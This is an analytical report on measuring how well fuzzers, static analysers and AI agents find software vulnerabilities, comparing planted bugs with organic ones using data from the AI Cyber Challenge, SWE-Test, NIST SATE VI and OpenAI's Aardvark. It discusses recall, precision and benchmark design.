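Zhang and colleagues could not fully separate these causes because the teams sent the organizers only selected records of their systems' activity. They treat a high score as evidence that a system's methods worked, but not a low score as evidence that they failed. Similarly, a correct proof shows that a system could find a particular flaw, but a miss is weak evidence that it couldn't unless the system was running properly and had time to search.

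The combined result of 54 flaws (86%) is less sensitive to breakdowns, since another system could often find what a broken one missed. But it came from seven systems with separate budgets, so anyone using just one of them shouldn't expect to find 86% of the flaws. For future contests, Zhang and colleagues recommend recording each system's intermediate steps and having the organizers run baseline systems alongside the competitors. The records would show whether a system ever examined the code containing a flaw, and the baselines would show, during the contest, which flaws an ordinary fuzzer can find.

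## What counts as a miss or a false alarm when the program also has unknown bugs?

Testers know which bugs they planted, but the host program also has organic bugs that nobody has found yet, so the list of planted bugs is only partial ground truth. A planted bug that the tool doesn't report counts as a miss. If the tool reports something that isn't on the list, the report may be a false alarm or a zero-day, and testers can't tell which from the list alone.

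In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 flaws on the organizers' list. Zhang and colleagues count another 25 zero-days that the systems found outside the list, all but two of them in tasks that also had planted flaws. If the organizers had counted everything outside their list as a false alarm, they would have rejected nearly a third of the real vulnerabilities that the systems found.

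### Two precision figures for the same reports

Suppose testers plant 20 bugs in a program and a tool sends them 50 reports. Fourteen reports each match a different planted bug. The testers check the other 36 and conclude that six describe organic bugs and 30 are wrong.

The tool found 14 of the 20 planted bugs, a recall of 70%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 48% to 85% using Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

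Precision is the share of reports that are correct. If the testers count all unmatched reports as wrong, precision is 14 out of 50, or 28%. If they check those reports and find that 6 describe organic bugs, precision is 20 out of 50, or 40%. Counting only matches can also give tools of different quality the same score. A better tool might send 50 reports, of which 14 match planted bugs and 16 describe organic ones. Its true precision would be 60%, but the testers would still score it at 28%.

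Even the 40% figure depends on how many bugs the testers planted. With no planted bugs, the same tool would presumably have sent only the 36 other reports, six of them correct, for a precision of 17%. With 40 planted bugs and the same recall, precision would be 53%. For a maintainer, the 17% is the more relevant estimate of how many of the tool's reports on an ordinary program will be worth reading.

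In their 2025 benchmark, Pushkar and colleagues planted up to nine types of flaw per file and counted every answer that didn't match a planted flaw as wrong. They assumed that the original files from GitHub had no vulnerabilities, and they acknowledge that this penalizes models for correctly reporting bugs that were already there. The penalty can't have been large in most cases, because precision was above 99% in 75 of their 80 combinations of model, language and number of flaws. The biggest exception is Mistral-Small on C++ files with one planted flaw, where precision was 78%. Nobody checked how many of its unmatched answers were right. The results also contain at least one error, since Mistral-Small's figures for Python and C are identical to four decimal places.

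*A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026) compares tools' reports with a public vulnerability database and uses a more careful term for unmatched reports, "ground-truth-relative false positives". An unmatched report may describe a real vulnerability that the database doesn't have yet.

### Does the report describe the planted bug?

To calculate recall, testers first have to decide which reports match which bugs. This is hardest for tools that describe a problem without supplying an input that triggers it.

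The US standards institute NIST faced this problem when it tested static analysis tools, which search source code for bugs without running it. Delaitre, Black and colleagues (2023), in *SATE VI Report*, describe how analysts compared the tools' warnings with 75 known bugs in an old version of Wireshark, of which 26 were planted. (The toolmakers ran their tools in 2018 and 2019, so the scores say little about current products.) The analysts rated each warning on a five-step scale, which Loembe, in *SATE VI Preliminary Results*, defines by the bug's source, where the bad data comes from, and its sink, where the data does damage:

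- Match: the tool found both the source and the sink.
- Alternate: it found the sink but a different source.
- Partial: it found the source, the sink or a point in between.
- Hint: it found neither, but the warning could lead a developer to the bug.
- Miss: it found nothing relevant.

NIST counted a bug as found if the rating was partial or better. Three of the anonymous tools show how much depends on that choice:

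| | Recall if only full matches count | Recall under NIST's rule | Recall if hints count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool D | 11% | 17% | 33% |
| Tool F | 1% | 16% | 19% |
| Tool H | 12% | 16% | 17% |

The three tools score almost the same under NIST's rule. But Tool F fully identified only one bug, and Tool D gave a useful clue to twice as many bugs as it got credit for.

Rating warnings by hand is slow, so researchers now give much of the work to language models. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on 30 publicly disclosed flaws in real web applications, each of which let users see or change things they had no right to. These are organic bugs, but the matching problem is the same. A simple program first discarded every report that pointed to the wrong part of the application. This left 66 of the 6,398 reports from Semgrep, a scanner that looks for suspicious patterns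 in code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged whether each remaining report described the disclosed flaw. A security researcher repeated 85 of these judgments without seeing the model's answers and agreed with 81. This is good evidence that the model's judgments are reliable, but the check didn't cover the first filter, which would discard a correct description attached to the wrong file.

A tool that only has to answer "buggy" or "correct" can give the right answer without finding the real defect. In a study of hardware designs, Mahmud had two models check the explanations behind 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts, with a third model settling disagreements. About 94% of the explanations named the real defect. But Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the buggy designs buggy and correctly explained the defect in only 41% of them.

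### When a working proof is not enough

Testers can run a proof of vulnerability and see what happens, but four cases from the AI Cyber Challenge show that the result doesn't always establish which bug a system found, or whether it found one.

Systems that grouped crashes by function counted the five near-identical overflows in shadowsocks-libev as one bug. Either count is defensible, since a maintainer might well regard them as one mistake made five times. Counting them as one would reduce the contest's total from 63 flaws to 59. Grouping too finely produces duplicates, which the contest treated as neither right nor wrong.

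NIST had a similar problem with four planted bugs in SQLite that all caused errors in the same function. Some tools reported a bug in that function without showing how the bad data got there, so the analysts couldn't tell which of the four they had found. Delaitre and colleagues recommend giving each planted bug its own copy of such a function. When there is a proof, testers can also remove the planted bugs one at a time and see which removal stops the crash, much as Klees and colleagues matched crashes to fixes. Magma's canaries make this testing unnecessary by recording which bug's trigger condition was true.

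One flaw in systemd made the program free the same memory twice, but caused a crash only on the second run. The organizers ran each proof 100 times by default, but some systems tested their proofs only once, saw no crash and discarded them. These were scored as misses even though the systems had produced valid proofs. Contest organizers can prevent this by telling competitors exactly how the proofs will be run.

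The sanitizer that most systems relied on could not detect the flaw in dav1d, so a tool might trigger the flaw and still get no credit. Testers can find such cases by rerunning the tool's saved inputs with every relevant sanitizer.

In pdfbox, one easily triggered hang kept fuzzers from exploring the code that led to two memory-exhaustion flaws. Missing those flaws is weak evidence that a fuzzer couldn't have found them in a program without the hang.

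Delaitre and colleagues call this bug shadowing. To avoid it, they planted bugs in functions that the program rarely called, and after adding each bug they ran the proofs for all the earlier ones. If a proof triggered the wrong bug, they fixed the conflict or removed a bug. Testers can also put each bug into its own copy of the program, as the LAVA developers did for LAVA-1, but then 20 bugs require 20 runs. Neither method helps if the blocking bug is an organic one that the testers don't know about.

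A tool can also miss a flaw by chance, especially if it is based on a language model. Duarte and colleagues ran their own tool, ABSENTIA, five times on each of eight smaller test cases. It found 68% of the flaws in an average run, 75% in at least one run and 50% in all five. Any of these figures could be reported as its recall, so a comparison of two tools needs the same number of runs for both.

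### Controls for false alarms

The simplest control is an unmodified copy of the host program. If a proof that matches no planted bug also crashes the original, the tool has found an organic bug. If it crashes only the modified copy, the testers probably added a bug by accident, as LAVA sometimes did. The unmodified copy is less useful for tools that send only written reports. It has unknown bugs too, so a report about it could be a false alarm or a zero-day, just like an unmatched report about the modified copy.

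Testers can at least check whether a tool still reports a known bug after it has been fixed. In NIST's test, Tool D found 13 of the 75 bugs in Wireshark, but it still reported six of those 13 in the fixed version. It was probably reacting to code that looked risky, whether or not the bug was there. ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30 disclosed flaws but still reported two of them after the fix, so its score drops to 17 if those two are excluded.

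This control reveals false alarms only where the known bugs were. Duarte and colleagues neither rewarded nor penalized reports about anything else, because the fixed applications may have other, undisclosed flaws. They measured precision separately by having another model, Claude Opus 4.8, check ABSENTIA's reports against the code. It confirmed 51% of them.

Mahmud could measure false alarms directly because hardware designs of at most a few hundred lines can come with a version that passes its tests. He gave 12 models the buggy and the correct version of 114 designs, one at a time. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of the bugs and rejected 59% of the correct designs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 without extended thinking missed 3.5% and rejected 2%. A test with only buggy designs would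 have wrongly ranked GPT-4.1 higher. This method doesn't carry over to large programs such as Wireshark, because nobody can supply a version that is known to be correct.

Another control is to include tasks with nothing planted. Zhang and colleagues write that eight of the contest's 48 tasks had no planted bugs, though their list of tasks shows 12. The systems found two zero-days in these tasks. For tools that send written reports instead of proofs, such tasks would also show whether a tool reports nonexistent problems when it is primed to find some. Pushkar and colleagues prepared a set of files without planted flaws, which could have tested this, but give no results for it.

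Testers can also give a tool false reports and see whether it rejects them. The contest's organizers sent out 13 reports of possible vulnerabilities, five of them false. The system from 42-b3yond-6ug judged ten correctly and Shellphish's judged nine. A system that accepted every report would have got eight right. Ten out of 13 is also compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 50% to 92%. Team Atlanta's system accepted a report only if it matched one of the system's own proofs, yet it accepted two of the five false ones, so matching is a source of error for the tools as well as for the testers.

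Even with these controls, people still need to check the unmatched reports. If there are too many, testers can check a random sample, but a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the testers in the earlier example have time for only 12 of the 36 unmatched reports and find that two describe organic bugs. The best estimate for all 36 is six, which is the true number in that example, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 15. The tool's precision could therefore be anywhere from 32% to 58%.

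### SWE-Test: a test without a list of bugs

*SWE-Test*, from September 2026, criticizes measuring recall against a fixed list of bugs because an agent gets no credit for finding a real bug that isn't on the list. Its main tasks avoid this problem by requiring only an input that makes a real program take a particular branch.

The researchers built these tasks by running the fuzzer AFL++ on 16 C and C++ programs. Whenever an input made a program take a branch that no earlier input had taken, they could record the branch, the path to it and the input. They kept 60 of these branches as tasks and hid the inputs. An agent has up to 24 hours per task to find an input that makes the program take the branch. An automatic grader then runs the program on the agent's input and awards 2 points if the program takes the branch, 1 point if it only reaches the right function, and less than 1 if it gets partway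 there. No one has to match reports to bugs, and unknown bugs don't make an answer ambiguous.

The agents tried each task with and without feedback on how close an input came to the branch, which they could use to improve the input. The table shows the share of tasks solved by seven models, all running in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents.

| Model | With feedback | Without feedback |
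|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | 8.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 8.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | 1.7% |
| Mean | 36.4% | 19.3% |

The partial points help explain the failures. With feedback, the agents reached the right function in 75% of attempts, but took the required branch in only about half of those. So in most failed attempts, the agent had found the right function but couldn't find an input that met the branch's condition.

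These scores are fairly rough. Each agent had one attempt per task, and Qwen3.8-Max's 33 successes in 60 tasks (55%) are compatible with a true rate of 42% to 67%. Scores also depend heavily on the software around the model. With feedback, Qwen3.7-Max solved 30% of the tasks in Claude Code, 13.3% in Qwen Coder and none in Terminus 2. The test included no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so 55% isn't necessarily the limit of what AI agents can do.

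*SWE-Test* also has an open-ended part with 11 programs. Agents had 12 hours per program to reach new code and look for bugs along the way. They started from inputs a fuzzer had collected in 72 hours, so the code that was easy to reach was already covered. Five models found 13 different bugs in six of the programs. The researchers confirmed the bugs by hand and used the projects' own bug reports and fixes to identify duplicates.

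The score for this part is the gain in code coverage, and confirmed bugs are listed separately. Overall, models that gained more coverage tended to find more bugs, but this does not always hold within a single program. In CPython, the standard implementation of Python, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained the most coverage and found no bugs, while Qwen3.8-Max-Preview gained a third less and found two.

The 60 branch tasks don't test whether an agent notices that something is wrong. An agent that only reached the faulty line in FFmpeg would have done no better than the fuzzers. The tasks also cover only code that a fuzzer has already reached. They provide little evidence about flaws such as missing access checks, where the code is often easy to reach.

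*SWE-Test* also cannot measure recall, because the 13 bugs in the open-ended part may be most of the bugs the agents could have found in those 11 programs, or only a few of them.

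## Does success on planted bugs predict the discovery of real ones?

A score on planted bugs might predict how tools rank at finding organic bugs, how many organic bugs a tool will find or miss, or, if the score is low, that the tool can't find organic bugs. There is some evidence that planted bugs can rank tools, but very little that they can predict these counts. In several clear cases, a tool scored low for reasons unrelated to its ability.

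Each of these claims can fail without the others. In this made-up example, three tools search the same program, and their recall on organic bugs could turn out in different ways:

| | Planted bugs found | Organic bugs found: steady ratio | Organic bugs found: same order only | Organic bugs found: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 80% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Tool B | 60% | 30% | 12% | 25% |
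| Tool C | 40% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If tools consistently score twice as high on planted bugs as on organic ones, a tester can halve each planted score to get the organic one. If only the ranking of the tools is the same, the tester can pick the best tool but can't tell how much it will miss. If the ranking is reversed, a tester who relies on planted bugs will choose the worst tool.

### Estimating how many bugs remain

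The idea of calculating a number from planted bugs dates from the early 1970s. It is called error seeding, and Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, usually gets the credit for it. Suppose testers plant S bugs and a tool finds s of them. It also finds n organic bugs, out of an unknown total N. If the tool is equally likely to find either kind, its recall should be about the same on both:

n ÷ N ≈ s ÷ S, and therefore N ≈ n × S ÷ s

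For example, if a tool finds 16 of 20 planted bugs and 10 organic ones, its recall on the planted bugs is 80%. The estimated total is 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5 organic bugs, so two or three remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some, releasing them, and checking what share of the marked fish turns up in the next catch.

With only 20 planted bugs, the 95% confidence interval for the tool's recall runs from 58% to 92%, which puts the total number of organic bugs between about 11 and 17. But if the tool actually finds only 20% of organic bugs, the expected total is 50, and 40 remain. The range falls far short of 50 because it accounts for bad luck in the sample but not for a difference between planted and organic bugs. Planting more bugs makes the wrong estimate look more certain. If the tool finds 160 of 200, the range narrows to between about 12 and 14.

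In principle, the tester can correct the estimate by multiplying it by how many times easier the planted bugs are to find, which is four in this example. But calculating this factor requires the tool's recall on organic bugs, which is what the tester wanted to know.

In the AI Cyber Challenge, the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, and Zhang and colleagues count 25 zero-days. Error seeding gives an estimate of 25 × 63 ÷ 54, or about 29 organic bugs, so only about four should have been left in all 24 projects. But the team that came fourth lists on its site, FuzzingBrain, eight bugs it reported after the contest in just four of those projects: three each in PDFBox and Mongoose, and one each in curl and libxml2.

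This is not a clean test of the method. The team wrote new harnesses, so some of the eight may have been out of reach during the contest, and others may have entered the code later. The curl bug lets someone bypass a login check, which would not normally cause a crash, so the contest couldn't have counted it. At best, then, the estimate of four covers bugs that crash a program through the contest's own harnesses, and anyone who read it as the number of vulnerabilities left in the software would have been badly misled.

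Testers can also estimate the total number of bugs without planting any, by comparing two tools' organic finds. Suppose one tool finds ten organic bugs, another finds eight, and four are the same. The second tool found 40% of the first tool's bugs. If it also found 40% of all the bugs, there are 20 in total. This assumes that the second tool is no more likely to find a bug the first tool found than any other bug. Both tools tend to find the easy bugs, so the estimate is usually too low.

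### Artificial faults in software testing

Software testing researchers have studied a similar substitution for decades, but they use it to judge sets of tests instead of bug finders. They make many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one simple mutation like those in Mahmud's hardware study. A set of tests detects a mutant if at least one test fails on it, and the set's mutation score is the share of mutants it detects.

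In the best-known comparison with real faults, *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), René Just and colleagues studied 357 real faults from five Java programs. They found that tests which detect more mutants also tend to detect more real faults, even after accounting for how much code the tests run. For 73% of the real faults, tests that detected the fault also detected additional mutants of the usual kinds. The rest had no such counterpart, so a mutation score gives little indication of whether tests would detect them.

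Other comparisons mostly found similar results for mutants, but not for bugs planted by hand. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) describes the first comparison, in which Daran and Thévenod-Fosse found that mutants and real faults caused quite similar errors and failures. It also describes later work in which faults planted by hand made tests look worse at detecting faults than they were. So artificial faults can also be too hard to detect, depending on who makes them and how.

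*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković et al., 2021) studied almost 15 million mutants that developers had seen during their work. It also examined code changes that had introduced serious faults, and found evidence that mutation testing would have shown developers mutants that no test detected, and that tests written to detect them could also have caught the real faults. This suggests that mutants can point to gaps in testing, but it does not mean that a test suite that detects 80% of mutants also detects 80% of real faults.

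Differences in the number of tests can also make mutation scores look more predictive than they are. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites a large study by Papadakis and colleagues, who found that mutation scores correlate only weakly with the detection of real faults once the number of tests is held constant. Suppose sets of 10 tests detect about 20% of mutants and 10% of real faults, while sets of 100 tests detect about 60% and 30%. Across all the sets, those with higher mutation scores also tend to detect more real faults. But among the sets of 100 tests, the one with the highest mutation score may detect no more real faults than the others.

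A bug-finding tool that runs for a week finds more planted bugs and more organic bugs than one that runs for an hour. If a comparison mixes running times or budgets, scores on planted bugs will appear to predict organic finds even if they don't help identify the better method.

Mutation scores also depend on the choice of denominator. One score in *Oracles That Cannot Fail* is 26% if mutants that no test reaches count as missed, and 41% if they are left out. The same choice applies to planted bugs that a fuzzer never reaches, with the added problem that some may be impossible to reach.

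*Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) used mutants to evaluate fuzzers. Results for ordinary tests don't automatically apply to fuzzers. Many mutants only make a program give a wrong answer, which a test can catch but a fuzzer usually misses because it detects only crashes. Vulnerabilities differ too, because a vulnerable program normally passes all its tests. The software-testing evidence makes it plausible that artificial faults can stand in for real ones, but those studies didn't examine the kind of bug that zero-day hunters look for.

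### Do planted bugs put tools in the right order?

The obvious check for fuzzers would be to rank the same tools on LAVA-M, on Magma and on organic bugs. Bundt and colleagues wanted to know whether conclusions from planted bugs carry over to real software, but their eight fuzzers found no organic bugs, so they had no organic ranking to compare. Even on planted bugs, no fuzzer beat all the others in every test. They also left out Redqueen, a fuzzer with excellent reported results on LAVA-M, because it needed processor features and access rights that their computers didn't provide.

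Which tool ranks higher can depend on how the bugs were planted. For example, KLEE found more of LAVA's bugs than AFL did, but fewer of the bugs that Apocalypse planted in the same nine programs. At most one of these rankings can match the ranking on organic bugs, and the experiment doesn't show which, if either, does.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *SWE-Test*. Its branch tasks are not planted bugs, but they do have known answers. Five of the models also took part in its open-ended search for bugs, which makes it possible to compare their results on the two kinds of work:

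| Model | Branch tasks solved with feedback | Branch tasks solved without feedback | Confirmed organic bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 55.0% | 50.0% | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 26.7% | 5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 8.3% | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | 8.3% | 2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 15.0% | 0 |

(A preview version of Qwen3.8-Max did the bug search.)

Apart from one tie, the scores with feedback are in the same order as the bug counts. If the two were unrelated, this would happen only about once in 60 times. The match is worse without feedback, since Qwen3.7-Max came third but found no bugs. This makes sense because the agents also got feedback during the bug search, on how much new code they had reached. A test may predict discovery better if the agent can work as it would in a real search.

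Five models is a small sample, and half of the 18 finds came from one program, the JavaScript engine QuickJS. The models also differ a lot in general ability, so many other difficult programming tests might have put them in the same order. A more useful test would be whether the scores can separate models that are about equally good at programming.

### How many zero-days did the contest systems find?

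The AI Cyber Challenge is the largest test in which AI systems searched for planted and organic bugs in the same programs with the same budget limits. But the published counts of the organic bugs differ:

| Account | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA, August 2025 | 18 | 6 in C and 12 in Java |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 25 | 10 in C and 15 in Java |
| Woeste, after disclosure | 27 | Issues that engineers could reproduce |

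DARPA announced its figure while the bugs were still being reported to maintainers, and Carney described the information as incomplete in slides from the same event. Zhang and colleagues later had access to the organizers' database, so their figure of 25 is the better count of what the systems found during the contest. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that the security company Ada Logics reproduced 27 issues in the follow-up. The accounts don't explain the remaining difference of two, which could come from different ways of separating duplicates.

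Some of these bugs are not zero-days in the strict sense. The systemd maintainers independently found and fixed one of DARPA's 18 at about the same time. Woeste reports that Google's OSS-Fuzz service had already found another, which the project hadn't fixed. Some issues also weren't what a project considers security problems. The developers of poi, the Java library for Microsoft Office files, tell users to expect any type of error when it processes a document, so by their rules a file that merely causes an error is not a vulnerability.

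Of the 25 organic bugs, 13 were in poi and pdfbox. Most of the 15 Java bugs make a program run out of memory or recurse too deeply. Four of the ten C bugs are integer overflows, which may or may not do any damage. The organizers designed the planted flaws to be vulnerabilities, while the organic finds include anything that made a program fail, so the two groups also differ in severity.

The counts also show why a planted score can't predict how many organic bugs a tool will find in a program. The systems found one organic bug in Wireshark, which had 12 planted flaws, and nine in Pdfbox, which had nine planted flaws. The number found depends partly on how many organic bugs the program contains, which can't be inferred from the planted ones.

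Comparing the two rounds of the contest gives a similar result. The share of planted bugs that teams found a little more than doubled between the semifinal and the final, while the number of real bugs they found rose from one, in the database SQLite, to 18 by DARPA's count. But the final also covered about five times as many projects, and the teams had more time before it to improve their systems.

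### Planted and organic finds by team

Zhang and colleagues also chart which bugs each team found. The table adds what each team spent on computing and language models:

| Team | Planted flaws found, of 63 | Organic bugs found | Money spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 33 | 10 | $103,300 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 30 | 10 | $39,800 |
| Theori | 28 | 7 | $31,800 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 23 | 6 | $75,400 |
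| Shellphish | 22 | 7 | $57,800 |
| Trail of Bits | 21 | 8 | $39,600 |
| Lacrosse | 0 | 1 | $7,800 |

For five teams, the total of planted and organic finds differs by one from the number of correct proofs in the official scoring, so differences of one bug between teams are not meaningful. The teams' own early reports do little to resolve these discrepancies. Team Atlanta counted six organic bugs in August 2025, including the one from the semifinal. Trail of Bits (2025) mentioned a proof for a bug that the organizers hadn't planted, but gave no total. FuzzingBrain reports 28 finds, including six zero-days, four of which other teams also found.

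Planted scores and organic finds have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, but most of that comes from Lacrosse, whose system broke down. Without Lacrosse the correlation is 0.74, which with only six teams could easily be chance (p is about 0.10).

Even a reliable correlation would not prove that finding planted flaws and finding organic bugs take the same skill. Systems that kept running had more time to find both, just as larger test suites detect more mutants and more real faults. The teams' spending also differed more than tenfold, although they all had the same limit. To learn whether planted flaws measure skill, researchers would need to compare the systems while all of them were running and using similar resources.

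Breakdowns may also explain why the columns disagree most on Trail of Bits, which came sixth on planted bugs but third on organic ones. Most of the organic bugs were in tasks from the second of the contest's seven phases, when its system was still working well. Many planted bugs came later, after the system had largely stopped working. So the gap between its two ranks probably reflects the schedule more than any special talent for organic bugs.

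The top two teams on planted flaws were also the top two on organic bugs, and the two teams used quite different methods. This is modest evidence that planted flaws can identify the strongest systems. It does not show that planted flaws can rank the four teams in the middle, which are separated by only seven planted flaws and two organic bugs.

### What the teams found afterwards

DARPA then paid the finalists to search important software for real bugs. Each team could earn up to $200,000, with at most $10,000 per project. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects by the time the payments ended in March 2026. The projects include Android, Linux, SQLite and the data-storage program Redis.

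DARPA paid out $830,000, exactly $10,000 for each of the 83. Since $10,000 was also the limit per project, 83 may be the number of payments rather than vulnerabilities, with several teams paid for work on the same project. Woeste's figures for just three of the teams add up to 109, though they may cover a longer period and include bugs that earned no payment.

| Team | Planted flaws found in the contest | Organic bugs reported afterwards |
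|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 33 | 25, in 16 projects |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 30 | 22, of which 12 were in or related to the Linux kernel |
| Fuzzing Brain | 23 | 62, in 26 projects |

This ranking is nearly the reverse of the ranking on planted flaws. That is only weak evidence that planted flaws fail to predict real discoveries, because the teams chose their own projects and set their own time and budgets. They may also have counted bugs differently. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of Fuzzing Brain's 62 bugs and 17 of Team Atlanta's 25. The bugs also vary in difficulty, since a vulnerability in the Linux kernel can take far more work than a crash in a small library.

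The later work also required skills that the contest hadn't tested. The contest supplied the harnesses, but FuzzingBrain describes having a language model write new ones for each project, aimed at code that existing tests didn't reach well. The team ran most of them for at least 20 hours. It then checked that each crash was a fault in the project and not in the harness, and says that under 5% of its reports were false alarms. A system could find planted flaws very well with a ready-made harness and still be unable to write a good one.

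Cybersecurity Dive adds that the teams had to make their systems accept a wider range of software and produce reports that people can read. Trail of Bits had to work from compiled code to examine medical devices, so it built an entirely new system. The 83 bugs show that the contest helped produce teams and software that can find organic bugs, but not how well the original systems' contest scores predicted that ability, since the systems had changed.

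### OpenAI's 92% and ten CVEs

AI companies also report planted and organic results side by side. In 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* announced an AI agent (renamed Codex Security in March 2026) that searches a company's code for vulnerabilities. In tests on selected "golden" repositories, Aardvark found 92% of the "known and synthetically-introduced vulnerabilities", which OpenAI says demonstrates "high recall and real-world effectiveness". OpenAI also reports that Aardvark found numerous vulnerabilities in open source projects, ten of which received CVE identifiers.

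The announcement does not give the number of flaws in the test. If Aardvark found 23 of 25, its true recall on such flaws could be between 75% and 98%. If it found 230 of 250, the range would be 88% to 95%.

A bigger omission is how many of the flaws were planted. Suppose 80 of 100 flaws were planted and 20 were known organic ones. Aardvark could have reached 92% by finding all 80 planted flaws but only 12 organic ones, a recall of 60% on organic bugs. It could also have reached 92% by finding all 20 organic flaws and 72 planted ones. The two cases have opposite implications for transfer. Even a high score on the organic flaws could partly reflect memory, since these were known vulnerabilities and OpenAI doesn't say whether they were public before the model's training.

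Aardvark examines each change to a program as developers make it, and when someone connects a new repository, it scans the history of past changes. If the test repositories recorded each planted flaw as a recent change, Aardvark had a strong hint about where to look. Like the contest's change-based tasks, the test would then be a fair test of reviewing new code, one of the product's main uses, but not of finding old flaws.

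The ten CVEs show that Aardvark can find some real vulnerabilities, but OpenAI doesn't report how many projects it searched, how many reports it sent or what the search cost. Ten CVEs would be more impressive from 12 projects than from 5,000. Aardvark may also have found more than ten vulnerabilities, because many real ones never receive a CVE.

OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate either, though Aardvark tries to trigger each flaw in an isolated environment before reporting it. The rate matters a lot when bugs are rare. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2% of code changes introduce a bug, or 12 in every 1,000. A tool with 92% recall would catch about 11 of those 12. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the other 988 changes, it would also raise about 49 false alarms.

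To make the two results comparable, OpenAI would have to publish recall separately for planted and known bugs, along with the number of each. It would also have to report everything Aardvark found in a fixed list of open source projects, including false alarms, and how much it spent on each project. Outsiders still could not calculate Aardvark's recall on unknown bugs, but they could check whether versions that score higher on planted bugs also find more real ones for the same money.

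*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that OpenAI has since used on its newer models. The test contains 344 known, naturally occurring vulnerabilities: 103 in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, 104 in Firefox's engine and 137 in the Linux kernel. The best system, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, solved 58% of them. While building and running the test, the researchers also found two zero-days in V8, one of which earned a $20,000 reward from Google.

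The zero-days show that an agent working on known bugs can come across unknown ones. But they were a by-product of the whole project, and two finds are too few to compare models. The test used no planted bugs, so it can't measure how well results on planted bugs carry over to real ones. It does provide a recall figure for organic bugs alone, out of a known total, which Aardvark's 92% does not.

### When a low score doesn't show inability

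Lacrosse is the clearest example of a system that failed on planted bugs but could find real ones. It got credit for one correct proof in the whole contest. DARPA reports that every team found at least one real vulnerability, so that proof must have been for a real bug, which means Lacrosse missed all 63 planted flaws. It missed them because of a breakdown, but a tester who saw only the planted score would have concluded that the system couldn't find vulnerabilities.

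Time limits can have the same effect. In Lee and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 often ran out of time but solved most of the tasks it completed. A longer limit would probably raise its score without any change in its ability to understand the code. Lee and colleagues also found that Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code tended to solve different browser tasks. One system may miss a bug that another with a similar score would find easily, so a miss is not good evidence that the bug is hard for AI systems in general.

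Planted bugs can also pose obstacles that are rare in organic bugs. For example, AFL did poorly without a dictionary mainly because it failed to guess arbitrary four-byte numbers, and most organic bugs don't require such guesses.

A low score is more informative when the tester has ruled out these explanations. If a system runs normally, examines the right code, has plenty of time, and misses 20 out of 20 planted overflows with no unusual trigger, its true recall on such overflows is very likely below 14%. That would be a good reason to doubt that it finds similar organic overflows, but it wouldn't be evidence about how well the system finds other kinds of bugs, such as missing access checks.

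### An experiment that would measure transfer

To measure transfer, researchers would have to test the same systems on planted and real bugs in the same programs, with equal budgets. The real bugs must have been unknown when the AI models were trained, or the models might have memorized them. But researchers also need to know what the bugs are to calculate recall.

Researchers can satisfy both conditions by testing AI models on old software releases. They would choose models whose training data ends on a certain date, take the releases of several large programs from that date, and wait about a year while other people and tools report bugs that were already in those releases. They would then run the models on the old releases without internet access. By then the bugs would be public and mostly fixed, so nobody would have to keep a dangerous vulnerability secret for the experiment.

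Each program would come in three versions:

| Version | Known bugs in it |
|---|---|
| Organic | The bugs that others reported during the year |
| Matched | The same release with those bugs fixed, and one similar planted bug for each |
| Ordinary | The same release with those bugs fixed, and planted bugs made by a standard method |

For the matched version, the researchers would pair each organic bug with a planted bug of the same type. The two should be about equally far from the main path, require reading a similar amount of code to understand, and cause a failure that the same sanitizer can detect. The people who plant the bugs should not be the ones who run the systems, and the systems should not be told which version they have. Every version needs the same harnesses, options and time limits. Each system should run several times on each version because results vary by chance, and the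 researchers should repeat any run that breaks down.

Suppose a system finds 30% of the organic bugs, 32% of the matched bugs and 75% of the ordinary planted bugs. Testing on ordinary planted bugs overstates recall by a factor of 2.5, and the properties used for matching account for nearly all of the difference. If the system instead finds 75% of the matched bugs, planted bugs must be easier for some other reason, such as the way the code looks.

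The researchers could test whether planted bugs predict organic recall by recalculating the factor of 2.5 on half of the programs and using it to predict organic recall on the other half. They would also need to check that the factor is similar across systems. If it is 2.5 for one system and 6 for another, no single correction will work for all systems, even if planted bugs rank them correctly.

The experiment would need about 100 bugs of each kind to distinguish reliably between a recall of 60% and one of 40%. That many real bugs should be available, since Magma's maintainers counted 246 new public vulnerabilities in nine programs over about four years, though some of those were in code written during that time. Testing the ranking also requires many systems, because with only seven, even a rank correlation of 0.75 could be due to chance.

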